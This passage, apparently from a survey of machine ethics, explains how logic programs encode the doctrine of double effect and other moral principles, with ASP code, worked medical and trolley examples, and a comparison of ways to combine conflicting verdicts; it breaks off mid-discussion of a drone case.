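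Intentions do matter in another of their examples. Two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and one of the cars has learned to like killing dogs. Both hit the dog. The effects are the same, but only the car without the bad intention complies with the doctrine. A purely causal clause like `dde2` gives the same result for both cars, because the dog's death is not a means to anything. Checking a system with the explicit approach therefore requires access to its intentions, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that a system whose inner workings are entirely hidden cannot be verified in this way.

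Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also consider the doctrine of triple effect, which the philosopher Frances Kamm proposed for cases like the looping side track, in which the collision with the man saves the five. Her doctrine allows an action in which harm serves as a means, as long as the agent does not intend the harm. They claim that their version of double effect subsumes hers through the condition on means, apparently because every action that passes F1 to F4 also passes the tests without F4. But pushing the third person fails only F4, so these weaker tests would permit the push. To allow the loop and still forbid the push, the program would have to derive that someone who pushes a person in front of a trolley intends the collision, which it doesn't do in these simulations.

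The condition on means also rules out some heroic acts. A man who jumps in front of the trolley to save the others breaks it, because the harm to him is what saves them. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) summarizes a later version that allows self-sacrifice. In that version, an agent may use a bad effect as a means if it knows that it alone will suffer the effect. The agent must still not intend the bad effect, and the net benefit must still exceed the threshold.

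This exception requires the agent to know that he himself is the person who will die. A man might know that the heaviest person on the bridge will die without realizing that he is that person, in which case he would not be knowingly sacrificing himself. The later version also changes the first two conditions so that the agent need only believe that the action is not forbidden and that its benefits are large enough. An agent with badly mistaken beliefs can therefore comply while doing great harm.

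### From single actions to plans

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel included double effect in HERA, a software library they presented in 2017. As Lindner explains in *Felix Lindner Publications*, the library represents moral situations as "causal agency models" and can assess them by several principles, including utilitarianism. A robot called IMMANUEL uses HERA to explain ethical decisions to people.

A robot usually has to carry out a sequence of actions, and judging each one separately can give the wrong result. A utilitarian judging each step alone would reject any step that reduced utility, even if it made a much larger benefit possible later. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, therefore apply ethical principles to whole plans. They divide double effect into five conditions by separating the requirement to intend something good from the requirement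 not to intend anything bad. They treat the planner's goals as its intentions, so they don't need a modal logic.

The programmer gives each action and each fact a utility. In the switch case, pulling the lever has a utility of 0. The one man's survival counts as 1 and his death as −1, while the survival of the five counts as 5 and their death as −5. A plan's value is the sum of the utilities of the facts in its final state, which is 4 if the agent pulls the lever and −4 otherwise. Pulling the lever also satisfies the other conditions, because the agent's only goal is to save the five and the man's death does not contribute to it.

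Pushing the man off the footbridge leads to the same totals, but Lindner and colleagues give the action itself a utility of −1, so it fails the first condition before the question of means arises. Berreby and colleagues classed the same push as indifferent in itself and relied on the causal rule to exclude it. Both programs rule out the push, but for different reasons, and neither derives its classification of pushing from anything more basic.

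Because only the final state counts, a harm that ends before the plan does is ignored. A plan that causes hours of severe pain would score as well as a painless one if the pain had stopped by the end. Lindner and colleagues leave it to the programmer to make the final state record such harms.

Their definitions also differ in how much computation they require. Both this paper and its 2020 journal version, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, cover these differences. The deontological principle is the easiest to check. It permits a plan if no action in it has negative utility, so a program can read through the plan once and look up each action's utility.

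A "do no harm" principle takes more work to check. It permits a plan only if every harm in the final state would still be there no matter which of the plan's actions were skipped. Checking actions one at a time is not enough. If a plan gives someone two lethal doses of poison, skipping only one still leaves the person dead, but skipping both prevents the death. A plan with 20 actions has more than a million combinations of actions that could be skipped. Still, a single combination whose removal prevents a harm shows that the plan is impermissible, and a program can check that combination quickly once it has found it.

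Checking the utilitarian principle means comparing the plan's final state with every state that any plan could reach, so it is at least as hard as planning. Suppose that only reaching a certain goal has any utility. Doing nothing is then permissible exactly when no plan can reach the goal. Finding out whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in planning languages of this kind. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method is fast in every case.

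Double effect avoids this last comparison because its fifth condition requires only that the plan's own effects be good on balance. The doctrine can therefore permit a plan that kills one person to save five when another plan would save all six. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left out the condition that the harmful action must be unavoidable. That condition would exclude such a plan, but a program would have to search for alternatives to check it.

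*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) treats such computational demands as a question for moral theory too. It proposes a "Moral Tractability Thesis", on which a theory meant to guide action should be feasible for agents with limited resources. In the experiments of *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), a planner generally took longer as the number of moral considerations increased, although absolute prohibitions were comparatively easy to process.

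### Which harms did the agent cause?

Every encoding of double effect depends on a list of the action's effects. If a harm is missing from that list, the program cannot identify it as a means or weigh it against the benefits. The account of causation determines which effects are listed, so it affects the verdict before any ethical rule applies.

In *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (2018), Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia refine their earlier account by adding omissions, which occur when an agent could perform an action and doesn't. A program can now represent a failure to rescue a drowning child. The paper also distinguishes causing a harm from enabling someone else to choose it. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, Pat causes the harm and John only enables Pat's action.

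*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023) identifies several mistakes in how other programs link actions to harms. Some programs list "one person dies" as a direct effect of pulling the lever. This makes pulling the lever much like shooting someone, so the program may class it as bad in itself. Other programs compare the situation before and after the action and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots one of the people on the track before the trolley arrives, such a program attributes that death to the bystander at the lever.

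According to Sarmiento and colleagues, HERA uses a better method, the "but-for" test used in law, but it still fails in some cases. The test counts an act as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. They describe two factories that start production at the same time and release waste water into a lake. Either discharge alone would pollute the lake so badly that a village downstream loses its drinking water. If either factory had not started, the village would still have lost its water because of the other, so by the but-for test neither factory caused the harm. A program for double effect would then have no bad effect to assess, and both factories would pass.

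The "do no harm" test for plans doesn't solve this problem. It removes actions only from the agent's own plan, which works when the same person gives both doses of poison but leaves the other factory's discharge in place.

Sarmiento and colleagues adopt a test by the legal scholar Richard Wright (not the Wright of *Rightful Machines*). Under this test, something is a cause if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result but would not have been sufficient without it. The first factory's discharge belongs to one such set and the second factory's to another, so both discharges are causes.

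Timing also matters. Suppose the first factory pollutes the lake and the second starts discharging a few hours later. The 2015 and 2017 rules of Berreby and colleagues count an event as a cause of its usual effect if that effect holds afterwards, even if it already held before, so they would treat the second factory as another cause of the lake being polluted. Sarmiento and colleagues count only the changes an event makes, so for them the late discharge did not cause the village to lose its water. They translate their definition into ASP and prove that the program finds exactly the causes it specifies.

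This repair covers only the factual question of who caused what. One factory makes loudspeakers and the other makes medicine that patients need to survive, and that difference may well affect whether each was right to start production. Sarmiento and colleagues deliberately keep it out of the test for causation and leave it to the ethical rules.

### Several tests in one principle

Those ethical rules already come from more than one moral tradition. Lindner and colleagues say their first condition implements deontology and their fifth implements a weaker version of utilitarianism. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) accordingly classes double effect as a hybrid theory. In the 2017 framework of Berreby and colleagues, the code shows this combination, because the third clause reuses the result of a consequentialist principle that the framework also applies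 on its own.

This complicates the objection of Cointe and colleagues, who cite the doctrine as an example of the logic-based approach that they think can judge an option by only one principle. Double effect is one principle in the sense that it gives one verdict on each action, but a program reaches that verdict by applying several tests and rejecting the action if it fails any of them. It would therefore reject pushing the onlooker, however many lives the push would save, because the push uses the onlooker's death as a means.

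## Why is the theory of the good left as a parameter, and what does that change?

The proportionality test in double effect weighs an action's harms against its benefits. Before a program can apply it, someone has to say which effects are harms, which are benefits and how much each one matters. In many of the programs described so far, the user decides this. In Ganascia's program, the user states whether lying is better than murder, and in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's, the user gives a death a utility of −1.

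Philosophers disagree about what is good, which is one reason to leave the theory of the good open. Dyoub and colleagues call defining the good a controversial task because there are so many competing theories. If a programmer built in happiness as the only good, the program would be of little use to someone who cares about respect for rights, even if both think people should do whatever has the best consequences.

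What counts as good also depends on where a program is used. Berreby and colleagues point out that some values are specific to a context, such as the workplace or the education of children, and that autonomy might matter most for adults and safety for children. Programs for a hospital and a stock exchange could follow the same rule against disproportionate harm, but would almost certainly need different lists of harms.

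Some principles also need very little from a theory of the good. Double effect needs only a label on each effect, such as "bad" for a death and "good" for a cure, to check whether a harm is a means to a benefit. The check gives the same result whether death is bad because it ends a happy life or because it violates a right. Only the proportionality test needs amounts of good and bad. A flat ban on killing, like the ban on theft in the four-line program, doesn't need even the labels, so a programmer who wants only constraints doesn't have to settle what is good. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) draws the same contrast between consequentialist systems, which maximize weighted sums, and deontological ones, which enforce constraints whatever the consequences.

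### Four models

The 2017 framework of Berreby and colleagues puts the good in a module of its own. The program has four parts, which they call models:

| Model | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The actions performed, the initial situation, and the preconditions and effects of each event | A record of what happens and what is true at each moment |
| Causal | That record and the same description of events | A record of which events are consequences of which |
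| Good | The user's values or rights, their weights, and the events that promote or violate them | A label and a weight for each event |
| Right | The causal record, the labels and weights if a principle needs them, and any prohibitions or aims | "Permissible" or "impermissible" for each action under each principle |

The action and causal models are meant to contain no ethics. If the doctor gives treatment Alpha to 100 patients, the action model calculates how many recover, die or stay as they were. The causal model traces these events back to the doctor's decision. For treatment Gamma, it also records that 30 deaths led to 30 cures. The model of the good labels the event "kill 20 patients" as bad without referring to the doctor. The model of the right then uses the label and the causal record to evaluate the doctor's action.

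A framework `F` consists of four models `<A, C, G, R>`, and an action `a` is permissible if the four together entail `permissible(a)`. The verdict therefore depends on the choice of `G`, the model of the good, unless the principle does not use it.

### Putting numbers on the good

The user can define the good by values, by rights, or by both. An event is good in relation to a value if it displays that value, bad if it displays the opposite, and neutral otherwise. Rights leave no neutral ground. An event that involves people is bad in relation to a right if it negates the right, and good if it does not. Slightly simplified, the two rules are:

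```
bad(E,X,M)  :- right(M), effect(E,involves(X)), negates(E,M).
good(E,X,M) :- right(M), effect(E,involves(X)), not negates(E,M).
```

`E` is an event, `X` is the number of people it involves, and `M` is the right. Because `not` is negation as failure, the second line makes every event that involves people good unless the program can derive that the event negates the right.

The next step turns the labels into a number:

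```
weight of an event =
    sum over its good effects of (people x group weight x value weight)
  - sum over its bad effects  of (people x group weight x value weight)
```

The group weight lets a user count some people more than others, such as children more than adults. The value weight (or the weight of a right) lets the user treat helpfulness as more important than politeness, or the right to life as more important than the right to property. Suppose an event is helpful but impolite to five people, and the user gives helpfulness a weight of 3, politeness a weight of 1 and everyone a group weight of 1. The event weighs (5 × 3) − (5 × 1) = 10. An action's total weight is the sum of the weights of all the events it causes.

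### Three treatments under eight principles

In the medical example, the doctor's only value is helpfulness. Curing a patient displays it, killing a patient displays its opposite, and leaving a patient unchanged does neither. Helpfulness and each patient have a weight of 1. Alpha cures 15 patients and kills 20, for a total of −5. Beta cures 30 and kills 25, for a total of +5. Gamma cures 50 and kills 30, for a total of +20.

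Berreby and colleagues apply eight principles to the three treatments:

| Principle | It forbids an action if ... | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | it has bad consequences and no good ones | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Least bad consequence | its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of an alternative | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
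| Benefits versus costs | its total is negative | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Act utilitarianism | an alternative has a higher total | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Rule utilitarianism | the totals of all actions under the same rule add up to less than zero | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Code of conduct | it causes a killing | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
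| Kant's formula | it causes an event that involves people and is not its aim | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Double effect | it is bad in itself, causes a harm that leads to a benefit, or has a negative total | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible |

Alpha's worst consequence is the least bad of the three because Alpha kills the fewest patients. Rule utilitarianism permits Alpha for a different reason. The programmer has put all three treatments under the rule "give uncertain cures", and their combined total, −5 + 5 + 20, is positive even though Alpha's own is −5. If Alpha had a rule to itself, it would be impermissible. Double effect rules out Alpha because its total is negative and Gamma because its transplants depend on deaths it causes, so only Beta is permissible.

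### Replacing helpfulness with the right to life

Berreby and colleagues then run the program again with a doctor for whom the good is respect for the right to life. They replace the statements about helpfulness with statements that life is a right and that killing negates that right. The patients, treatments and principles stay the same.

The 65 patients whom Alpha leaves unchanged now count in its favour, because the event `null` involves them and doesn't negate their right to life. By the framework's rules, Alpha's total is 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, Beta's is 30 + 45 − 25 = 50, and Gamma's is 50 + 20 − 30 = 40. The verdicts become:

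| Principle | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Least bad consequence | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Benefits versus costs | **Permissible** | Permissible | Permissible |
| Act utilitarianism | **Permissible** | Impermissible | **Impermissible** |
| Rule utilitarianism | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
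| Code of conduct | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Kant's formula | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Double effect | **Permissible** | Permissible | Impermissible |

Only the four verdicts in bold differ from the first table. Act utilitarianism permitted only Gamma when the good was helpfulness, and now it permits only Alpha. Two doctors who both follow act utilitarianism and agree on every medical fact would therefore choose different treatments, one Gamma and the other Alpha, if they held these two theories of the good.

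The double-effect verdict on Alpha changes because the proportionality test uses the totals. The verdict on Gamma stays the same because the test for harmful means uses only the labels, and killing is labeled bad and curing good under both theories. The code of conduct and Kant's formula don't use the theory of the good, so replacing it can't affect their verdicts.

The reversal comes partly from the second line of the code for rights. That line counts a cured patient and an unchanged patient as +1 each, so curing people makes no difference to the total. A treatment's total is 100 minus twice the number of deaths. If the doctor could also withhold treatment, that option would leave all 100 patients as they were and score 100. A drug that cured 99 patients and killed one would score only 98, so act utilitarianism would forbid it. The same line makes the proportionality test very lenient. Double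 effect would permit a drug that cured nobody and killed 49 patients, because its total would be +2. Few defenders of a right to life would accept either result.

In 2018, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia changed the line in a longer French version of the framework, *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*. The user lists the state that each right protects, such as being alive. An event is good in relation to a right only if it brings about that state, whereas leaving the right intact used to be enough. In suitable cases, the program also counts preventing a bad event as a benefit.

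They don't rerun the three treatments with rights under the new rule, but the totals can be worked out. If the right to life is the only right, cures count for nothing and the totals are −20, −25 and −30. Act utilitarianism still permits only Alpha, but the benefits-versus-costs principle now forbids all three treatments, as does double effect. If the user adds a right to health with the same weight, the totals return to −5, +5 and +20, and act utilitarianism permits only Gamma again. "The good is respect for rights" is therefore too vague to settle what the doctor may do, because the answer depends on which rights the user lists and on whether merely respecting a right counts as a benefit.

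### What the weights decide

The 2018 version lets the user give each value one weight for doing good and another for doing harm, because many people think it is worse to do harm than to fail to do good. In the medical example both weights are still 1, so one cure offsets one death. Berreby and colleagues call the totals the net gain in lives saved, but they describe the disease as "harrowing and difficult to live with" and don't say it is fatal. Most of the cured patients would have lived anyway. Many doctors would refuse to trade one patient's life for relieving another's illness.

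The verdicts are sensitive to this choice. If a cure counts as 1 and the user varies the weight of a death, the totals and verdicts are:

| Weight of a death | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Act utilitarianism permits | Double effect permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | +5 | +20 | Gamma | Beta |
| 2 | −25 | −20 | −10 | Gamma | None |
| 4 | −65 | −70 | −70 | Alpha | None |

Act utilitarianism switches from Gamma to Alpha when a death outweighs 3.5 cures. Double effect stops permitting Beta at a much lower weight, 1.2 cures. The program can calculate these thresholds from the medical facts, but it can't determine whether the true weight of a death, if there is one, lies above or below them.

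Adding another value has similar effects. The 2018 version adds respect for the dead, which a transplant from a dead patient violates, and gives it the same weight as helpfulness. Gamma uses organs from 30 dead patients, so it loses 30 points and its total falls from +20 to −10. Act utilitarianism now permits only Beta, although Beta involves no transplants and its total hasn't changed.

Rule utilitarianism moves the other way. In this version, Beta and Gamma fall under one rule and Alpha under another. Gamma's loss lowers the sum for the shared rule from +25 to −5, so Beta becomes impermissible along with Gamma. (The accompanying text states that Beta becomes permissible under rule utilitarianism too, but the table of results and the arithmetic both give the opposite.)

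Berreby and colleagues suggest in the 2017 paper that weights can come from preferences, so that a preferred value gets a greater weight. But a ranking of the values doesn't determine how much greater, so a user still has to supply such numbers. Suppose the doctor ranks helpfulness above respect for the dead, and helpfulness has a weight of 1. Respect for the dead could then have a weight of 0.4 or 0.6. With 0.4, Gamma's total is 50 − 30 − 12 = 8, and act utilitarianism permits Gamma. With 0.6, Gamma's total is 2, and act utilitarianism permits Beta.

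Even a full set of weights doesn't settle how to combine them. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* calls the apparent computational simplicity of adding up utilities deceptive. In the 2018 version of the medical example, the patients have six variants of the disease, and no test can tell the doctor in advance who has which. Alpha cures 15 patients whom Gamma would kill, and it kills 20 whom Gamma would cure. A sum records how many people gain and lose but not who they are. As an alternative, Berreby and colleagues mention adding up the effects on each person separately and then comparing the people who fare worst. With helpfulness as the only value, that method could not choose between the treatments, because the worst-off patients die under either one.

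### Choices outside the model of the good

Some moral choices enter the program through the models that are supposed to be free of ethics. In the 2017 version, the deaths of 20 patients under Alpha are a single event. In the 2018 version, the programmer divides the patients into groups of five, and the death of each group is a separate event. Both versions have the same numbers of cures and deaths, the same value and the same weight.

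This change in the description can alter a verdict. The principle of least bad consequence ranks treatments by their worst single event. In 2017 those events were 20, 25 and 30 deaths, so the principle permitted only Alpha. In 2018 the worst event under every treatment was the death of one group of five, so it permitted all three. Berreby and colleagues discuss this effect and add a second version of the principle, which compares total harm and again permits only Alpha. A user who looked for moral assumptions only in the model of the good would miss this one, because it comes from how the action model divides up events.

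The division between the models is also less clean than the labels suggest. Berreby and colleagues class Kant's formula as purely deontological, so it shouldn't need a theory of the good. The 2017 version fits this description, because the programmer lists directly which events involve people. In 2018 they define involvement, as a first approximation, by the line

```
involves(E,X) :- bad(E,X,_).
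```

An event now involves a person only if it is bad for that person. This removes the odd result that leaving a patient unchanged could violate Kant's formula, but it makes the formula depend on what the user counts as bad. If the user's theory of the good did not count death as bad, Kant's formula would not forbid killing. The code of conduct's ban on killing does not depend on the user's theory of the good.

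### The case for and against leaving the good open

The main objection to leaving the theory of the good open is that the program does the easier part of the moral reasoning and leaves the harder part to the user. Berreby and colleagues want to move the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. Their program derives that Alpha causes 20 deaths, but not that 20 deaths outweigh 15 cures. If a patient's family asked why the doctor may not use Alpha, the program could show the subtraction but not explain why a death and a cure have equal weight. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that assigning weights is "nontrivial" and present their method as only an introduction to the many ways of doing it.

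Leaving the theory of the good open also makes it easy to choose one that gives the answer one wants. A doctor who favours Gamma can give deaths and cures equal weight, and one who favours Alpha can count a death as four cures. A third, who favours Beta, can add respect for the dead to what counts as good. Each can then truthfully say that act utilitarianism permits only the treatment they favour.

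Berreby and colleagues defend the design by arguing that separate modules let a user examine each assumption and replace it while keeping the others fixed. For example, only the model of the good changed between the runs in their two tables, so it must be responsible for the four changed verdicts. This comparison would have been harder to make if the program had mixed its account of the good into the rules for each case. In the French version, running the modules one after another also cut the time for the medical example from 14 seconds to 1.8.

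Leaving the theory of the good open also allows general results about the principles. In the 2018 version, one principle is more demanding than another if, in every situation and for every suitable theory of the good, it permits only actions that the other also permits. Double effect is more demanding than benefits versus costs because it includes that principle as a test. Benefits versus costs is more demanding than the ban on purely harmful actions because an action with only bad consequences has a negative total. A hospital whose staff disagree about the weights can still rely on these relations, as long as each person uses the same weights for all three principles. If the programmer had built in one theory of the good, the results would hold only for people who accepted it.

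If the theory were fixed in the code, the programmer would make the moral choice for everyone, and a user who disagreed would have more trouble finding and changing it. Cointe and colleagues complain that logic-based programs treat the good as a parameter, but their own model is open to the same complaint because it also leaves the content of the good to the user. The user states which actions support which values, for instance that giving to a poor agent supports generosity, and supplies moral rules such as "killing a human is immoral".

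The modular design is therefore a good answer to the charge that a program hides its moral assumptions, except for those that enter through the description of events, but it does not justify the weights. Any method that weighs deaths against cures needs an exchange rate between them, whether or not it uses logic, and the medical facts alone cannot provide one.

A user who can't justify an exact weight may still be able to justify a range. With helpfulness as the only value, Gamma has the highest total as long as a death counts for less than 3.5 cures, so an act utilitarian who is unsure whether a death counts for one cure or three doesn't have to decide. A doctor who follows double effect does have to decide in order to judge Beta, which is permissible if a death counts for one cure and impermissible if it counts for three.

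## Does a program with an open theory of the good have to use only one principle?

If the good is helpfulness, act utilitarianism permits only treatment Gamma and double effect permits only treatment Beta. The framework of Berreby and colleagues derives both verdicts in one run from a theory of the good that the user supplies. This seems to contradict the objection by Cointe and colleagues that, because the theory of the good is left open, a logic program can judge an option by only one principle.

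The sentence could mean at least three things. It could mean that such a program can use only one principle, or that it can apply several but only separately, so it never reaches a single overall judgment of an action. Or it could mean that logic has no way to combine verdicts at all.

### Room for several principles

A program can leave its theory of the good open and still use several principles, just as a payroll program can take a salary as input and calculate both the tax and the pension contribution. The framework has eight principles, and each clause includes the name of its principle, as in `impermissible(kant,A)`, so the program can hold opposite verdicts on the same action without contradiction.

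Cointe and colleagues build their own model in the same way. They define an ethical principle as a function whose inputs include the agent's theory of the good. Their demonstration program is also written in ASP and applies six such principles to eleven things Robin Hood might do, such as giving to Paul, stealing from Prince John or courting Marian. Their own program could not work if an open theory of the good allowed only one principle.

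The objection appeared a year before the eight-principle framework, and it describes the older programs better. Ganascia wrote a separate program for each of his three ethical systems. But his Kantian program compared no goods and was still as limited to one system as the other two, so the open theory of the good can't explain that limit.

### Eight verdicts and no overall judgment

The objection is correct about the 2017 framework if it means that the framework produces no overall judgment. The framework's formal definition relies on `permissible(a)`, but the code instead derives `permissible(kant,a)`, `permissible(dde,a)` and so on. A solver treats a predicate with two arguments as unrelated to one with a single argument, even if they share a name, and no clause in the paper derives `permissible(a)` from the eight verdicts.

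Berreby and colleagues leave out this step on purpose. They write that their framework assesses actions and is not concerned with what the agent then does with the result. Eight labelled verdicts may be enough for a doctor who wants advice, but they are not enough for a machine that has to act alone. Berreby and colleagues also write that principles must sometimes complement each other, which is possible only if something determines what happens when one principle permits an action and another forbids it. A project description from SCAI, the Sorbonne's centre for artificial intelligence, lists conflicts of norms among the problems for a doctoral thesis that builds on the group's work in ASP.

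Closing the theory of the good would not make the program derive `permissible(a)`. If the programmer wrote helpfulness into the code with a weight of 1, so that no user could change it, the program would still return the same eight verdicts on each treatment.

### From constraints to a veto

A few lines of code are enough to test whether logic can combine verdicts. The agent at the murderer's door must either lie or betray a friend, and both are forbidden. With the prohibitions written as constraints, the program is:

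```
do(lie) :- not do(betray).
do(betray) :- not do(lie).
:- do(lie).
:- do(betray).
```

The first two lines produce one answer set for each option, and the constraints discard both. The solver reports only that the program has no answer set, not which prohibitions clashed. It would report the same if the programmer had mistyped a rule. As Gupta and colleagues point out, constraints in ASP only check. They can't derive new conclusions, so the program gives no verdict to combine with anything.

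The programmer can instead label each prohibition with the principle it comes from:

```
action(lie).  action(betray).
principle(honesty).  principle(loyalty).
impermissible(honesty,lie).
impermissible(loyalty,betray).
permissible(P,A) :- principle(P), action(A), not impermissible(P,A).
```

This program has one answer set, in which honesty forbids the lie and permits the betrayal, while loyalty forbids the betrayal and permits the lie. This is not a dilemma in the sense that Cointe and colleagues adopt, because each principle can indicate the best option. The conflict is between the principles, and the answer set does not resolve it.

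Two more lines produce an overall judgment:

```
impermissible(A) :- impermissible(P,A).
permissible(A) :- action(A), not impermissible(A).
```

An action is now impermissible if any principle forbids it. The solver derives that lying and betraying are both impermissible overall. The agent still has no permissible action, but the program keeps an answer set, which records which principle forbids which action. Logic can therefore combine the verdicts of several principles. The framework of Berreby and colleagues already combines the three tests of double effect in this way.

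If the two lines are added to that framework, they forbid all three treatments. The code of conduct alone would do this, and so would Kant's formula. Even without both principles, all three treatments are forbidden if the good is helpfulness, because the principle of least bad consequence permits only Alpha and act utilitarianism permits only Gamma. Berreby and colleagues note that principles of this kind compare each action with its alternatives and pick the best, while others, such as double effect, judge each action by itself. If two comparative principles pick different actions and each forbids the actions it doesn't pick, no action is permitted.

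The result changes if the good is defined as respect for the right to life, as in the 2017 version. Without the code of conduct and Kant's formula, the remaining six principles all permit Alpha, so the veto rule permits Alpha too and forbids the other two. The theory of the good was a parameter in both cases, and the veto rule still gave an overall judgment, although that judgment depended on the theory chosen.

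A different line gives the opposite result:

```
permissible(A) :- permissible(P,A).
```

If this line replaces the veto, the program permits an action when at least one principle permits it. It permits all three treatments, because the ban on purely harmful actions allows each of them. The solver can run either version, so the choice between them has to be made on ethical grounds.

The veto makes a strong moral claim, that no principle ever gives way to another, even though it may look cautious. It also means that adding a principle can only remove permissible options, so a designer who adds a ninth as a precaution may leave the doctor with no permissible treatment. This would be tolerable if there were always an option that no principle forbade, but the medical example has none.

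### The same trouble in deontic logic

Logicians who study obligation met this problem long before anyone wrote it in ASP. Their subject is deontic logic, and its best-known system, standard deontic logic, writes `O A` for "it is obligatory that A". One of its axioms, called D, is:

```
O A  ->  not O (not A)
```

Under D, if something is obligatory, its opposite is not. In this system, whatever logically follows from fulfilling an obligation is also obligatory. Suppose that honesty obliges the agent at the door not to lie, that loyalty obliges him not to betray his friend, and that it is a logical truth that he avoids betrayal only by lying. He is then obliged both to lie and not to lie, which is a contradiction under D.

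In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent would also be obliged to paint the door green. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call this principle deontic explosion:

```
(O A and O (not A))  ->  O B
```

They argue that a logic that tolerates conflicts must not contain axiom D. Dropping D alone is not enough, because the two obligations combine into an obligation to lie and not lie, and every statement follows from that contradiction. The program with two constraints behaves much the same way, because it has no answer sets and every statement is therefore trivially true in all of them.

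Standard deontic logic also treats obligations to do the impossible and conflicts between obligations alike, ruling out both. If A is logically impossible, "not A" is a theorem, so "not A" is obligatory, and by D, A is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collapse of Conflicts into Impossible Obligations* gives the example of Romeo, who promises Juliet to square the circle. It is easy to accept that he has no obligation to do so, but much harder to accept that nobody can ever have two obligations that conflict. According to McNamara (2006), logics that allow conflicts now routinely distinguish the two cases.

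Programmers have found ways to keep an answer set when obligations conflict. Gupta and colleagues consider a case from Sartre, in which a man ought to join the French resistance and also ought to stay at home with his aged mother. If each obligation were an ordinary constraint, there would be no answer set. They let joining cancel the obligation to stay, and staying cancel the obligation to join:

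```
join :- not stay, not join.
stay :- not join, not stay.
:- stay, join.
```

With further lines that let the solver try each option, the program has two answer sets, one in which he joins and one in which he stays. Gupta and colleagues present this as a resolution of the dilemma, but the program doesn't select either one. It also leaves out what makes the case hard, which is that he lets someone down whichever he does. The first two lines both require only that he do at least one of the two things, so if he joins, he hasn't failed at anything.

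Another device is the weak constraint, which an answer set may violate at a cost. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, use it to encode conflicting norms. For the agent at the door, the two ordinary constraints would become:

```
:~ do(lie). [1:1]
:~ do(betray). [1:1]
```

The first number in each bracket is the penalty and the second is a level of importance. The solver looks for answer sets with the lowest penalty at the highest level, and uses lower levels only to break ties. Lying and betraying both have a penalty of 1, so both answer sets are optimal and the agent again has no decision.

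Hatschka and colleagues resolve Plato's dilemma, in which a mother has an obligation to meet a friend for dinner and her child has an emergency, by placing the obligation to help the child at level 3 and the dinner at level 2. The solver then returns a single answer set, in which she must help the child. Hardly anyone would dispute that ranking, but the programmer supplied it, and swapping the two numbers would have produced the answer that she must go to dinner.

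Some philosophers doubt that a better logic alone could explain how people reason with conflicting obligations. Nair argues in *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations* that no deontic logic can, and builds an account on the reasons that explain those obligations.

### Three frameworks and a drone

In *Embedded ethics* (2018), Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier applied several principles to the same decisions and compared the results. They work at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, and wanted a machine that could judge its possible decisions and explain the judgments. Their formal model is close to the event calculus. A decision, which may be to do nothing, leads to an event that changes some of the facts describing the world.

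Three ethical frameworks then judge each decision as acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined:

- The utilitarian framework sorts a decision's effects into good and bad ones. One decision beats another only if its good effects are preferable and its bad effects are preferable as well. If it wins on only one count, both decisions are undetermined.
- The deontological framework looks only at whether the designer has classed the decision as good, neutral or bad. It accepts anything that isn't bad.
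- Double effect applies its usual tests, apart from the one on intention. The model doesn't represent intentions, so Bonnemains and colleagues simply assume that the machine never wants a bad effect.

The first test is the footbridge case, assuming that one life is worth as much as another. Under the utilitarian framework, pushing the heavy man is acceptable and doing nothing is not. The deontological framework gives the opposite verdicts, because the designer has classed pushing as bad and doing nothing as neutral. Double effect rules out both. Pushing is bad in itself and uses the man's death as a means, while doing nothing lets five people die, which is out of proportion to the one life it spares. An agent that relied on double effect alone would therefore have no acceptable decision, as can also happen when two principles conflict.

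In the other case, which is original to the paper, a drone has orders to destroy a missile launcher that threatens a strategically important ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the launcher able to attack the factory. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher while the missile harms the civilians.

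The utilitarian framework can't compare people with goods such as equipment unless the designer ranks these two categories, which Bonnemains and colleagues call "fields". Without a ranking, both decisions are undetermined. If the designer ranks people above goods, the framework requires the drone to intercept the missile. Bonnemains and colleagues admit that such a ranking is crude, because any fact about people then outranks any fact about goods, regardless of size. The deontological framework can't settle the choice because the designer has classed both decisions as good.

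Double effect forbids the interception, because the destruction of the drone is the means by which the civilians survive. Its verdict on carrying on depends on how the program compares a set of harms with a set of benefits. The designer specifies which single harms are in proportion to which single benefits. In this case, harm to the civilians is in proportion to the safety of the factory but not to the survival of the drone. Two criteria extend these comparisons to sets:

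- *EachForOne*: every harm is in proportion to at least one of the benefits.
- *OneForEach*: for every benefit, at least one of the harms is in proportion to it.

Carrying on has one harm, to the civilians, and three benefits: the drone survives, the launcher is destroyed and the factory is safe. It passes EachForOne because of the factory. It fails OneForEach because the harm is out of proportion to the drone's survival. With people ranked above goods, the verdicts in the two cases are:

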